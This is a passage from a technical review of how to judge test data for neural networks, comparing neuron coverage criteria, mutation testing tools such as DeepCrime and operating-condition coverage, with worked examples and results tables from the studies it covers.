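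The 2020 study found that networks did not improve steadily as their training data gained coverage. To repeat that study, Yang and colleagues divided the training images into groups and altered the images in each group in turn. They added an altered image to the training data if the network misclassified it and it increased coverage. They then retrained the network on each of the growing data sets. None of their measures of the network's quality, such as accuracy on adversarial examples, rose or fell steadily with coverage.

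That result is weak evidence against coverage, because a measure can improve overall and still get worse at one step. The new comparison is more informative. Yang and colleagues retrained some networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and others on misclassified images that left it unchanged. If coverage identified the more valuable tests, the first group of networks should have been better. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487.

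The experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Several p-values are identical, which often happens when a rank-based test compares only a few results. Even so, the experiment gives a developer who already has a collection of failing tests no reason to prefer the ones that raise coverage.

Retraining also made the networks significantly less accurate on ordinary images, whether the added images came from DeepHunter or from adversarial attacks.

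### Coverage as a guide to finding failures

Many researchers use coverage to generate new tests, as Pei and colleagues did when they introduced it. The main alternative is to search directly for inputs the network gets wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in several steps and keeps the total change within a limit.

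Yan and colleagues found that PGD, a gradient-based method, uncovered more failures than DeepHunter, which is coverage-guided. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with both gradient methods, on data that included higher-resolution satellite images. The networks misclassified a significantly larger share of the gradient-based tests than of the coverage-guided ones (p < 0.001). Restricting DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, or to changes such as rotation and blurring, did not significantly affect its success.

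The comparison favours the gradient methods because they are designed only to make the network fail. It shows that coverage is an inefficient way to find adversarial examples, but a test set also has to show where a network works correctly.

Coverage-guided tests and gradient methods seem to expose different weaknesses, even when both are limited to changing pixel values. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on gradient-based examples, the networks became worse at classifying DeepHunter's images. Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the failures that the gradient methods had found. This is one of the better results for coverage-guided testing, but it may be due to DeepHunter's random alterations rather than its use of coverage. None of the five methods in the experiment applied the same alterations without using coverage.

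In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the effect of coverage more directly by modifying PGD to also try to increase neuron coverage. Yang and colleagues report that this made PGD worse at generating adversarial examples. According to Kim and colleagues, the same study found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural images and that coverage can correlate negatively with fault detection. Some loss is expected when a search has two aims, but if uncovered neurons were a good guide to hidden faults, trying to increase coverage should have helped PGD find adversarial examples.

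Criteria modelled on MC/DC have produced better results. Sun and colleagues generated tests for VGG16, a large network that classifies photographs, by looking for pairs of images that covered 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of neuron groups. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the tests were adversarial examples, depending on the size of the groups. Random changes did much worse in their experiments on digits. The team altered one image 100,000 times for each of the ten networks, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, and found an adversarial example for only one network.

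However, their method for the digit networks looks for the smallest change to an image that switches chosen neurons on or off, and such a search may find adversarial examples whichever neurons the tester chooses. Li and colleagues raised a similar concern in a short 2019 paper, where they called structural criteria for neural networks potentially misleading. As Dong and colleagues summarize it, adversarial examples are spread throughout the space that the criteria divide up. If so, a tester who makes small, targeted changes will find some in almost any part of that space. To show that coverage helped find them, a researcher would have to compare these tests with equally small, targeted changes made without regard to coverage.

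### A criterion without thresholds

The most developed attempt to repair neural coverage came from Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, which appeared at a major software engineering conference in 2023. They trace the weakness of earlier criteria to the assumption that a neuron is a separate unit, like a statement in a program. Neurons in the same layer work together, and a neuron below the activation threshold can still affect the answer. They proposed eight requirements for a better criterion:

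1. It describes the continuous output of neurons precisely, without sorting it into a few states.
2. It captures how neurons vary together.
3. It analyses how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed.
4. It takes account of density, so that common and rare outputs can be distinguished.
5. It can use information from the training data.
6. Computers can calculate it with matrix operations, which modern hardware performs quickly.
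7. Updating it after each new test is cheap.
8. It has no settings for the tester to choose.

The practical requirements came from experience with existing tools. Tests guided by earlier criteria spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage. Yuan and colleagues rewrote the calculations in matrix form, which made them more than 100 times faster.

Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), is based on variance and covariance. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its activation from its mean over all the tests. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means, so it is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. For a layer with m neurons,

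NLC of the layer = sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j ÷ m²,

where i and j each run through all the neurons in the layer and cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The NLC of the network is the sum over its layers.

In the two-neuron network from the previous sections, the input (1, 0) gives the activations 1 and 0, and (0, 1) gives 0 and 1. Each neuron has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.25. The absolute values of the four entries in the covariance matrix add up to 1, so the layer's NLC is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The faulty version with a weight of −2 produces the same activations on these two tests, so its NLC is also 0.25 and it passes both.

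Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC on nine networks, including some that process text and some that generate images. They report that NLC correlates with a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal errors. When they used NLC to guide test generation, the resulting inputs were more natural and exposed more errors, of more varied kinds. Kim and colleagues criticize much of the other evidence for NLC but consider this experiment well designed. It is probably the strongest support for using a neural coverage criterion to guide test generation.

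### What NLC gives up

Kim and colleagues mainly object that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance, which fell from 100 to 62.5 in the first section's example when the test set grew.

Yuan and colleagues had anticipated the problem and update the score only when a new test increases it, which makes it depend on the order of the tests. To see how much this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the standard test images 20 times for each of three networks on two data sets and recalculated NLC:

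| Network | Largest drop, CIFAR-10 | Largest drop, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

Each figure is the difference between the highest and lowest of the 20 scores, as a percentage of the highest. Typical differences are smaller. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was at most about 1% of the average score. This noise may not matter to a tool that generates thousands of tests, but it makes NLC unsuitable for deciding whether one test set is slightly better than another.

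NLC also has no upper limit, so a developer cannot tell how much testing remains. Yuan and colleagues argue that neural network coverage is not directly comparable to code coverage, and that developers should simply try to maximize the score. Kim and colleagues accept this for automatic test generation. In a safety standard, the lack of an upper limit would be a serious gap, because an assessor would have no level of NLC to require.

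Another objection concerns the formula itself. Adding up absolute values discards most of the information about which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give two covariance matrices for a layer of three neurons:

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each neuron | 4 | 4 |
| Covariance of neurons 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance of neurons 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance of neurons 1 and 3 | 0 | 2 |
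| NLC | 16 ÷ 9 | 16 ÷ 9 |

The scores are equal even though neuron 2 is linked to both other neurons in one case and to neither in the other. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume that the activations spread over. The determinants are 56 and 48, so they distinguish the two cases.

The determinant has its own drawback, which is that it is zero whenever one neuron's activation can be calculated exactly from the others. In the two-neuron example, the activations always add up to 1, so the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0, even though the tests are as different as possible. A neuron that never activates would also give its whole layer a score of zero. Kim and colleagues do not present the determinant as a complete solution, since it is slow to calculate for large layers and shares NLC's problems with added tests,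 ordering and upper limits.

Finally, summing across layers lets one layer dominate the total. In all the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total. Yuan and colleagues intended to measure all the layers, although one could argue that later layers should count more because they represent more meaningful features. Reporting each layer separately would avoid the problem, but one test set might then score higher on one layer and a second test set higher on another.

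These flaws follow largely from NLC's attempt to avoid arbitrary settings. Thresholds and sections make a criterion depend on such settings, but they also guarantee that coverage has a maximum and cannot fall as tests are added. NLC removed the settings and lost both guarantees. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure could still provide both guarantees, for example one based on the volume of activations that the tests reach, but it might be hard to compute.

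### Ranking test sets without known faults

To evaluate a criterion, researchers need to know which test sets are better. Yuan and colleagues assumed a ranking of test sets and checked whether each criterion reproduced it.

To test diversity, they compared the standard set of 10,000 test images with sets of 10,000 or 100,000 images made by adding random noise to only 100 of the originals. They assumed that a good criterion should score the standard set highest. This seems reasonable, because a person looking at the noisy sets would see the same 100 pictures over and over.

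Kim and colleagues object that noisy images may be more varied to the network than they look to a person. They compared the average activations of the standard set with those of noisy sets, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. Noisy sets made from 100 randomly chosen images differed from the standard set by only 0.00006, while sets made from 100 similar images differed by 0.011. So the choice of images matters, and a noisy set is not always much less diverse by this measure. But a set can match the average activations of 10,000 images without containing as many different situations. Noisy copies of daytime images would still be a poor substitute for images taken at night if a developer needs to know whether a car recognizes pedestrians in the dark.

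For fault detection, Yuan and colleagues assumed that adversarial examples should score higher than ordinary test images, and under many existing criteria they did. For a harder check, they used the same attack methods to alter 1,000 test images so slightly that the network's answers stayed the same. They expected this set to score lower than the 10,000 ordinary images because it was smaller and caused no new mistakes. Only NLC ranked the two sets in that order.

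Kim and colleagues also reject this assumption, because the altered images lie closer to the boundary where the network's answer would change and so may be useful tests. They checked this on 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network, generated with DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common developer mistakes. The ordinary images killed 44 mutants and the altered ones killed 46.

A difference of two mutants in one experiment undermines the assumption that the altered images must be worse tests, but it does not show that they are better. Kim and colleagues say they made their altered set from the original test set, and do not mention reducing it to 1,000 images. If the two sets were the same size, the experiment did not test the part of Yuan and colleagues' argument about size.

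Altered images that the network still classifies as before are a valuable control for adversarial examples. If coverage rises just as much for these images as for adversarial examples, the rise is due to the alteration and not the misclassification. This is a reason to be sceptical of any study that shows only that adding adversarial examples to the test set increases coverage.

### What counts as a fault

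In a conventional program, a fault is a mistake in the code, and a failing test is a sign of it. With a neural network, researchers usually have only the failures. Kim and colleagues point out that "fault" can mean an adversarial example, any other input that the network gets wrong, a coding error or a badly chosen training setting. The main studies made different choices:

| Study | Fault or weakness | Result for coverage |
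|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | Networks for the same task disagree | Coverage-guided search finds disagreements |
| Sun and colleagues | A small change alters a correct answer | MC/DC-style tests find many such changes |
| Dong and colleagues | The network has low robustness | Little or negative correlation |
| Yang and colleagues | The network misclassifies altered images | Raising coverage brings no significant benefit |
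| Yuan and colleagues | The network misclassifies adversarial or generated images | NLC ranks sets as expected and guides search well |
| Kim and colleagues | Mutants of the trained network | Altered images kill as many mutants as ordinary ones |

These choices help to explain why the results differ. Suppose a pedestrian-detection network has two weaknesses. It misses a pedestrian in daylight if someone slightly changes a few hundred pixels, and it misses most pedestrians at night because its training data contained few night images. Adding altered daytime images to the test set may push many neurons outside their usual range and so raise boundary coverage. Adding night images might raise it more, less, or not at all. A study that counts only adversarial examples would test the criterion only on the first weakness, though the second may cause more accidents.

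Kim and colleagues observe that research on neural coverage has concentrated on adversarial examples, with little or no evaluation of other mistakes. They attribute this partly to adversarial examples being known early and widely seen as a threat. They argue that such examples mainly concern security, and that correct behaviour on ordinary and borderline inputs is at least as important. The positive results for coverage in the table may therefore not apply to a safety case about night driving or heavy rain. The negative results are limited in the same way, since most also come from adversarial or artificially altered images.

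Counting failures can also be misleading, because a thousand altered versions of one photograph can produce a thousand misclassifications that all result from the same weakness. A test set with ten failures of different kinds may be more useful, but it would rank far lower by count. Retraining is a rough way to tell weaknesses apart. If retraining on one group of failures does not repair another, as happened with the failures from DeepHunter and the gradient methods, the two groups probably have different causes.

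In 2023, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa proposed a criterion based on the variety of test inputs instead of neuron activations. They train a separate network to describe each input with a short list of numerical features, then measure how many combinations of feature values the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It also complements activation-based criteria because it measures the inputs themselves.

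Kim and colleagues recommend evaluating future criteria on growing test sets, each containing all the tests in the previous one. A larger set would then always be at least as good as a smaller one, so researchers would not have to assume which is better. They could measure how much each criterion's score changes when the added tests expose new faults. There is still no comprehensive collection of real faults for such experiments, so Kim and colleagues suggest using mutation tools to plant faults in trained networks until one exists.

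## Can mutation scores be used to judge the test data of a trained model?

A tester can judge test data without measuring activations by deliberately making the model worse and checking whether the tests reveal the change. The faulty two-neuron network from the earlier sections, which has a weight of −2 instead of −1, is an example of such an altered model, or mutant. It survives the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though they achieve full neuron coverage, but the input (1, 0.4) kills it.

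### Changes before and after training

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed eight mutation operators to apply before training and eight to apply afterwards. The first eight change the training data or the training program, and the tester then trains a new model. They duplicate, mislabel, remove or reorder training examples, add noise to them, add or remove a layer, or remove a layer's activation functions. The other eight change the trained model directly, for example by adding random noise to weights, cutting off a neuron's effect on later layers, swapping two neurons or deactivating a whole layer.

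With thousands of test images, almost any mutant will get at least one wrong, so the ordinary mutation score would be close to 100% for every large test set. Ma and colleagues therefore count classes. A test kills class c of a mutant if the original model correctly assigns the test to c and the mutant does not. Then

mutation score = classes killed, added up over all mutants ÷ (mutants × classes).

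The mutation score depends strongly on the formula used. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, give an example with four images, of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7. The original model classifies all four correctly, one mutant gets the first two wrong, and another gets all four wrong. The ordinary score is 100%, because at least one image kills each mutant. The class-based score is (2 + 3) ÷ (2 × 10) = 25%. Another formula in use averages the share of mutants killed by each image, which gives 75%.

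Ma and colleagues compared balanced test sets with sets in which about 80% of the images came from one class. The balanced sets scored higher on all three of their networks. This is a weak test of the method, because a developer could find the same imbalance by counting labels.

### Why one wrong answer does not kill a mutant

A trained model gets some tests wrong even before mutation, so Ma and colleagues use only the tests that the original model answers correctly.

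Retraining causes a harder problem. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so running the same training program twice produces two different models. If each is 99% accurate on 10,000 test images, each makes 100 mistakes. Unless they get exactly the same images wrong, the first model will be right on some images that the second gets wrong. The ordinary definition would then count the second model as a killed mutant, even though the training program was not mutated.

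Post-training mutation avoids this problem because the tester compares the mutant with the model it came from. But the result may not hold for another model from the same training program. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) report in *MuFF* that existing post-training techniques often produce unstable mutants, whose behaviour varies between training runs and between applications of the same operator.

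The tester could instead require accuracy to fall by a fixed amount. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, compared this rule with a statistical one. In one experiment, they gave random wrong labels to 25% of the training images in one class of CIFAR-10. Taken together, the training runs showed a statistically significant fall in accuracy, but accuracy fell by more than 1% in only 24% of them. With a 1% threshold, two testers who each trained one mutant could easily have disagreed about whether it was killed.

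### How DeepCrime decides

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, built a pre-training mutation tool based on the statistical approach. They examined three collections of real faults in deep learning programs and discarded those that always crash the program, since any test would reveal them. From the rest they derived 35 operators and implemented 24. These include mislabelling or removing training data, changing the learning rate, stopping training too early and choosing a different loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce).

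To decide whether a test set kills a mutant, the tool:

1. trains the original program 20 times and the mutated program 20 times;
2. measures the accuracy of all 40 models on the test set;
3. checks whether the difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p < 0.05);
4. checks whether the difference is large enough to matter, using Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It must be at least 0.5.

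The test set kills the mutant only if the difference passes both checks. The following example uses invented figures, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points in every group.

| Training data removed | Average accuracy | Cohen's d | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 99.00% | – | – | – |
| 5% | 98.98% | 0.2 | 0.53 | Survives |
| 15% | 98.95% | 0.5 | 0.12 | Survives |
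| 30% | 98.90% | 1.0 | 0.003 | Killed |

If the tester had trained only one model of each kind, the one missing 30% of its data would have been the more accurate about a quarter of the time. The effect of the mutant in the 15% row is large enough to pass the check on d but fails the check on significance. With 20 models per group, a difference needs a d of at least about 0.64 to be significant, so the threshold of 0.5 has no effect. With more than about 32 models per group, the threshold stops a tester from killing mutants with negligible effects by training more models.

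DeepCrime also has to choose how much data to remove. It starts with the most extreme setting and repeatedly halves the range to find the mildest one that the tests can still kill. It uses the training data as a reference set of tests, because the model should be most sensitive to the examples it learned from. For each operator,

mutation score = settings killed by both the test set and the training data ÷ settings killed by the training data.

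If the training data kills every mutant that lost between 5% and 99% of its examples, and the test set kills only those that lost at least 25%, the score for that operator is (99 − 25) ÷ (99 − 5), or about 79%. The overall score is the average over all operators.

A score of 100% therefore means that the test set is as sensitive as the training data, which may itself have gaps. If neither contains night images, their absence does not lower the score. If only the test set lacks them, a tester could expose the gap by training a mutant without night images and seeing it survive. DeepCrime's operators for removing data select images by class, so the tester would have to write an operator that removes night images.

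### Telling weak test sets from strong ones

Jahangirova and Tonella examined 20 operators from DeepMutation and a similar tool, MuNN. Seventeen were informative at some setting, meaning that the full test set killed the mutant but at least one weaker set did not. The other three, which reordered training data, duplicated it or changed biases, produced no mutant that the full test set could kill.

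Only a narrow range of mutation settings is useful. On one digit-recognition network, removing training images of a single digit had no detectable effect until 75% were removed, and at 90% even the weakest test sets killed the mutant. Most changes to training data had to affect at least 25% of the selected examples to have a detectable effect. Ma and colleagues had changed only 1%, so many of their pre-training mutants may have differed from the original model no more than a retrained copy would.

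Jahangirova and Tonella also divided test images into an easy set, which the original model classified correctly with high confidence, and a difficult set of the same size, which it got wrong or was unsure about. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Network | Neuron coverage, easy / difficult | Mutation score, easy / difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, first network | 53 / 53 | 33 / 70 |
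| Digits, second network | 47 / 42 | 50 / 60 |
| Photographs, first network | 35 / 34 | 40 / 45 |
| Photographs, second network | 43 / 43 | 25 / 48 |

The mutation score was higher for the difficult set every time, while neuron coverage fell or hardly changed. The results for test set size are less consistent. According to the text, a random half of the test images always scored higher than a random 5%, but the paper's figures for the second photograph network are 57 for the half and 65 for the 5%.

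Humbatova and colleagues similarly compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++, a later version of DeepMutation with only post-training operators. For the two classifiers, the weak test set contained only inputs on which the model was completely confident. For the other two tasks, where the model predicts a number, it contained the inputs on which the model's error varied most between training runs.

| Task | DeepMutation++, weak / strong | DeepCrime, weak / strong |
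|---|---|---|
| Recognizing digits | 5% / 6% | 12% / 100% |
| Recognizing speakers | 6% / 8% | 47% / 85% |
| Steering a simulated car | 19% / 20% | 0% / 77% |
| Estimating gaze direction | 28% / 33% | 62% / 93% |

DeepCrime separates the weak and strong test sets far more clearly than DeepMutation++ does, but part of the difference may come from how the two scores are calculated. Humbatova and colleagues calculated the DeepMutation++ score as an average over individual inputs, so adding useful tests to a set of easy ones raises the score only slightly. The weak sets were also less than half the size of the strong ones in three of the four tasks, and about half the size in the fourth.

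For classifiers, both experiments define a weak test set as one without difficult inputs, which lie close to the boundary between two answers, where a small change in the model is most likely to alter the result. For steering and gaze direction, Humbatova and colleagues instead left out the inputs that the model handled accurately and consistently, because they expected a damaged model's errors to appear there first. The mutation scores responded to both kinds of weakness. But neither experiment removed a whole situation, such as driving at night, from the tests, so they provide no evidence that the scores would reveal such a gap.

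### Verdicts that depend on the training run

Even 20 training runs may be too few for a stable result. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an unchanged digit-recognition network 200 times, and then another 200 times for each of five amounts of training data removed. They repeatedly drew 20 original models and 20 from another group, applied DeepCrime's test, and recorded how often the mutant counted as killed.

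| Training data removed | Share of comparisons in which the mutant was killed |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% in the top row is close to the 5% error rate that the significance test allows by design. The middle rows matter more, because a tester who removes 12.38% of the data has about an even chance of finding that the mutant is killed. In the models that Humbatova and colleagues published, the test set killed the mutant trained without 9.29% of the data but not the one trained without 12.38%.

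Tambon and colleagues propose estimating the probability of a kill instead of giving a single verdict. They first treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If k out of N comparisons result in a kill, Bayes' rule then gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + N − k. For example, 80 kills in 100 comparisons give a distribution with a mean of 81 ÷ 102, or about 79%. Because the available trained models are themselves a sample, Tambon and colleagues repeat the calculation on random resamples of them and average the resulting distributions.

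Finally, Tambon and colleagues measure whether the averaged distribution is closer to that of a mutant that is always killed or one that never is. The mutants that lost 9.29% and 12.38% of their data were equally close to both, so the method can't classify either as killed or not killed. A mutation score that counts only the clear kills should be more repeatable, but they trained ten times as many models per mutant as DeepCrime does.

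### Predicting how many faults a test set will find

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested whether mutation scores predict the detection of naturally occurring faults. They used post-training mutants to reduce computation. Because a neural network's faults can't be traced to a line of code, they grouped misclassified images by visual features and treated each group as one fault. A test set detects a fault if it contains at least one image from that group.

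Their method, TEASMA, first finds these groups in the training data. It then draws many subsets of the training data, calculates each subset's mutation score and the share of faults it detects, and fits a curve that relates the two. For a new test set, the developer calculates the mutation score and reads from the curve the share of faults the set is expected to detect, along with a margin of error. People need to label the new images only if the prediction is high enough.

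Across seven networks and six image collections, the predicted and actual shares of faults were closely correlated, with an R² of at least 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit). The typical error was about 9 percentage points, compared with 17 for distance-based surprise coverage and 18 for Dola and colleagues' measure of input variety.

Most of the curves were far from straight, and they differed widely between networks. A mutation score of 80% might therefore correspond to most of the faults in one network and far fewer in another. On this evidence, a standard could not set one minimum score for all networks, but it could require developers to fit a curve for each one.

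Some of the correlation may come from subset size, as in the studies of ordinary programs, because a larger subset tends to kill more mutants and contain images from more groups. The method also assumes that the training and test data have similar distributions. It can estimate how well a test set samples the mistakes that show up in the training data, but not whether the network will fail in conditions missing from the training data.

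### The data, the training program or the model

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, question whether much of this work is mutation testing. In ordinary mutation testing, the tester changes the program and leaves the tests alone. They compare training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and revise the program until it passes them. In this comparison, the training examples are the tests, the training algorithm is the programmer, and the model is the program. On this view, an operator that mislabels training examples changes the tests rather than the program.

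Post-training operators change the program, but Panichella and Liem doubt that all of them represent realistic faults. A training algorithm follows fixed rules and will not duplicate a layer by accident. They also argue that the two classical assumptions do not transfer easily. It is unclear what a model "close to correct" would be, since a perfect fit to the training data is a sign of overfitting, where the model has learned peculiarities of its examples that do not hold for new inputs. It is also unclear what counts as a small mutation, because retraining without any mutation can change every weight.

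The objection about the training data is weaker when mutation scores are used to judge a separate test set, because that set stays the same while the training data changes. The training data also largely determines how the model behaves, which is why Ma and colleagues treat it as a source of defects alongside the training program. But DeepCrime does not keep the tests separate from the training data, since it mutates the training data and also uses the original version as its reference set of tests.

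Panichella and Liem recommend stating exactly what is being changed and what is being tested. Shulepov (2026) does this for published research code in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*. He changed experimental settings, such as the random seed, and ran the checks that each project already had. The checks detected 2 of 23 changes. This result concerns only the projects' own checks, not the quality of any model's test data.

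Ma and colleagues reply to the objection about realism that they meant their operators only to measure test quality, not to imitate human mistakes. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues add that what matters is whether the score predicts fault detection, and their results suggest that scores from unrealistic mutants can. Realism still matters to a developer who wants to know whether the tests would reveal a particular mistake, such as a wrong loss function. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) found that DeepCrime's mutants resemble real faults more closely than those of DeepMutation++. However, DeepCrime makes only one change at a time, and *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that real faults can involve several.

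Mutants of a trained model are also less useful for deciding which tests to add. In ordinary code, a surviving mutant points to a specific line and often to the missing test. Jahangirova and Tonella concede that developers cannot tell from a surviving change to a network's layers what data to add. *DeepMetis* (2021) describes a tool that automatically searches for inputs that kill more mutants. As with tests generated for code coverage, a higher score does not show that the new inputs are realistic or that their expected answers are correct.

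### The cost of retraining

Humbatova and colleagues trained 13,400 mutated models to evaluate DeepCrime on five small systems. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared the two kinds of mutation on LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 weights. Their analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime.

Repeated retraining is practical only for fairly small models, because the total time grows with the length of each training run. If one run takes a day, training 20 copies of the original and 20 of each of 100 mutants takes 2,020 days, or five and a half years, on the same equipment. With 200 copies of each, as Tambon and colleagues used, it would take 55 years. For the largest models, a developer may be able to do only one full training run, which leaves no second copy of the original for measuring the normal variation. Developers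 of large models therefore have to rely on post-training mutation.

In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) try to make mutants as realistic as pre-training mutants without retraining. They train a network on pairs of original and mutated models to predict how a given mistake in training would change the weights. Applying the predicted change to a new model produces a mutant. Their collection contains 25,252 pairs, made with 11 DeepCrime operators from 71 small classifiers.

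On 12 programs with real faults, the predicted mutants behaved more like the faulty models than DeepMutation++'s mutants did (p = 0.018). But they were not significantly closer to the faulty models than mutants made by changing the weights by the same amount in a random direction, so it is uncertain whether the learned part of the method helps to imitate real faults. Ahmed and colleagues tested only multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, so the results do not show that the method would work on a large image or language model.

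### Mutants that lead to a hazard

A change to a model can lower its accuracy without making the system around it less safe. If a car's camera network misses a pedestrian for a tenth of a second, the car may still brake in time. In *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shin (2026) proposes mutating the messages between the parts of a driving system instead of the network. For example, a mutant could delete a detected pedestrian from the messages to the planning software for one second, add a nonexistent obstacle, or shift an object's position.

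The operators come from a hazard analysis. Engineers first list the commands that could be dangerous, such as maintaining speed when someone is ahead, then work out which missing or wrong messages could cause them. They run each mutant through a set of simulated driving scenarios. A scenario weakly kills the mutant if the steering, throttle or brake commands change but the safety outcome does not. It strongly kills the mutant if the car breaks a safety rule that the original system obeyed.

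Suppose the mutant hides a pedestrian for one second. On an empty road, nothing changes and the mutant survives. If the pedestrian is far away, the car brakes later but still stops, which is a weak kill. If the pedestrian steps out close to the car, the lost second causes a collision, which is a strong kill. Shin would consider the scenarios adequate only if they strongly killed every non-equivalent mutant.

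This avoids retraining, so the size of the network matters much less. It also makes clear that it tests the driving scenarios. It does not evaluate the image set developers use to test the camera network in isolation, so it complements the other methods.

The proposal has no experimental results yet, and its rule for equivalent mutants could hide the test gaps that the score is meant to find. Shin suggests treating a mutant as equivalent if it does not change the control commands in any scenario. If the test set contained only empty roads, every hidden-pedestrian mutant would count as equivalent and be excluded from the score. The rule could also keep a mutant that changes the commands but never causes a collision because another safety mechanism, such as a separate radar, always prevents it. The tests would then be required to strongly kill a mutant that no scenario could strongly kill.

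Shin also notes that driving simulators can give different results on repeated runs of the same scenario, so this method needs a statistical definition of killing too. Nobody has yet shown that scenarios which kill simple message mutants also reveal the complex interaction faults behind real accidents. Shin calls for a public collection of real driving-system faults, similar to Defects4J for Java, to test this.

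## Can coverage of the operating conditions replace coverage of the structure?

Test data can leave out night driving without lowering neuron coverage or the mutation score. A more direct way to find such a gap is to list the conditions the network must handle and check which ones the tests include. The stated range of these conditions is called the operational design domain.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that the car industry uses "operational design domain" for the operating conditions of the whole vehicle, while the European aviation regulator, EASA, uses it for those of the learned component alone. The component's domain needs more detail because developers also use it to check that their data are complete and representative. For example, a car's domain might just include "rain",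 while its camera network's domain might have to distinguish a wet lens from a clean one.

### Combinations of conditions

Suppose the domain of a pedestrian-detection network has five conditions with four values each:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Dawn, day, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Road | Motorway, country road, city street, car park |
| Pedestrian's clothing | Dark, light, coloured, reflective |
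| Pedestrian's movement | Standing, walking, running, crouching |

Testing every combination of five conditions with four values each would take 4^5 = 1,024 tests. Pairwise coverage only requires every pair of values from two different conditions, such as night and rain, to appear together in at least one test. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five conditions, and each choice gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 160 pairs. Each test covers 10 pairs, so the tester needs at least 16 tests, and 16 are enough if no pair appears twice.

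These 16 tests leave out 1,008 of the 1,024 full combinations and 480 of the 640 possible combinations of three values. Suppose the network misses pedestrians only when they wear dark clothes at night in rain. Night and rain appear together in exactly one of the 16 tests, and that test includes only one of the four kinds of clothing. If the tester assigns the values at random, the chance that it includes dark clothes is one in four. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 64 tests.

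Whether testing pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* bases its criterion on a finding that testing combinations of a few parameters can be highly effective. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes testing only pairs as a limitation, because inputs in real systems typically interact in much larger groups.

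Domain coverage has two advantages over neuron-based criteria. An engineer can read a missing combination and write a test for it, and retraining the network does not change the result. But domain coverage is closer to checking that tests cover the requirements than to measuring structural coverage. DO-178C calls for both, partly because structural coverage can help reveal functions that nobody specified. A list of specified conditions cannot reveal them, so domain coverage replaces only part of what structural coverage does for ordinary code.

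### Conditions learned from the data

Before counting combinations of conditions, someone has to label each test image with its weather, clothing and so on. For some data, such as handwritten digits, the relevant conditions are not obvious. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this work with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn from the training images without labels. The encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into a similar image. The numbers may correspond to features such as the thickness or slant of a digit.

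Byun and colleagues divide the range of each number into k sections that contain equal shares of the training data. With d numbers per image, there are k^d possible combinations of sections, or cells, and

coverage = cells that contain at least one test ÷ k^d.

In their illustration, two numbers, each divided into ten sections, give 100 cells. They selected 45 of 49 digit images, deliberately leaving out 2s and 6s, and these filled 34 cells. When they used the decoder to draw images for the empty cells, some were 2s and 6s, showing which digits were missing.

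For the main evaluation, they used seven numbers, each divided into five or six sections, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. They trained nine networks and assembled large pools of test images, including damaged ones and some from other sources. They then went through each pool in random order and kept every image that filled a new cell, up to 10,000. The table shows the share of the chosen tests that the networks got wrong. The last column is for a different method, which picks the inputs the network is least certain about.

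| Task | Random choice | Chosen for coverage | Least certain inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing digits | 11% to 12% | 7% to 8% | 31% to 41% |
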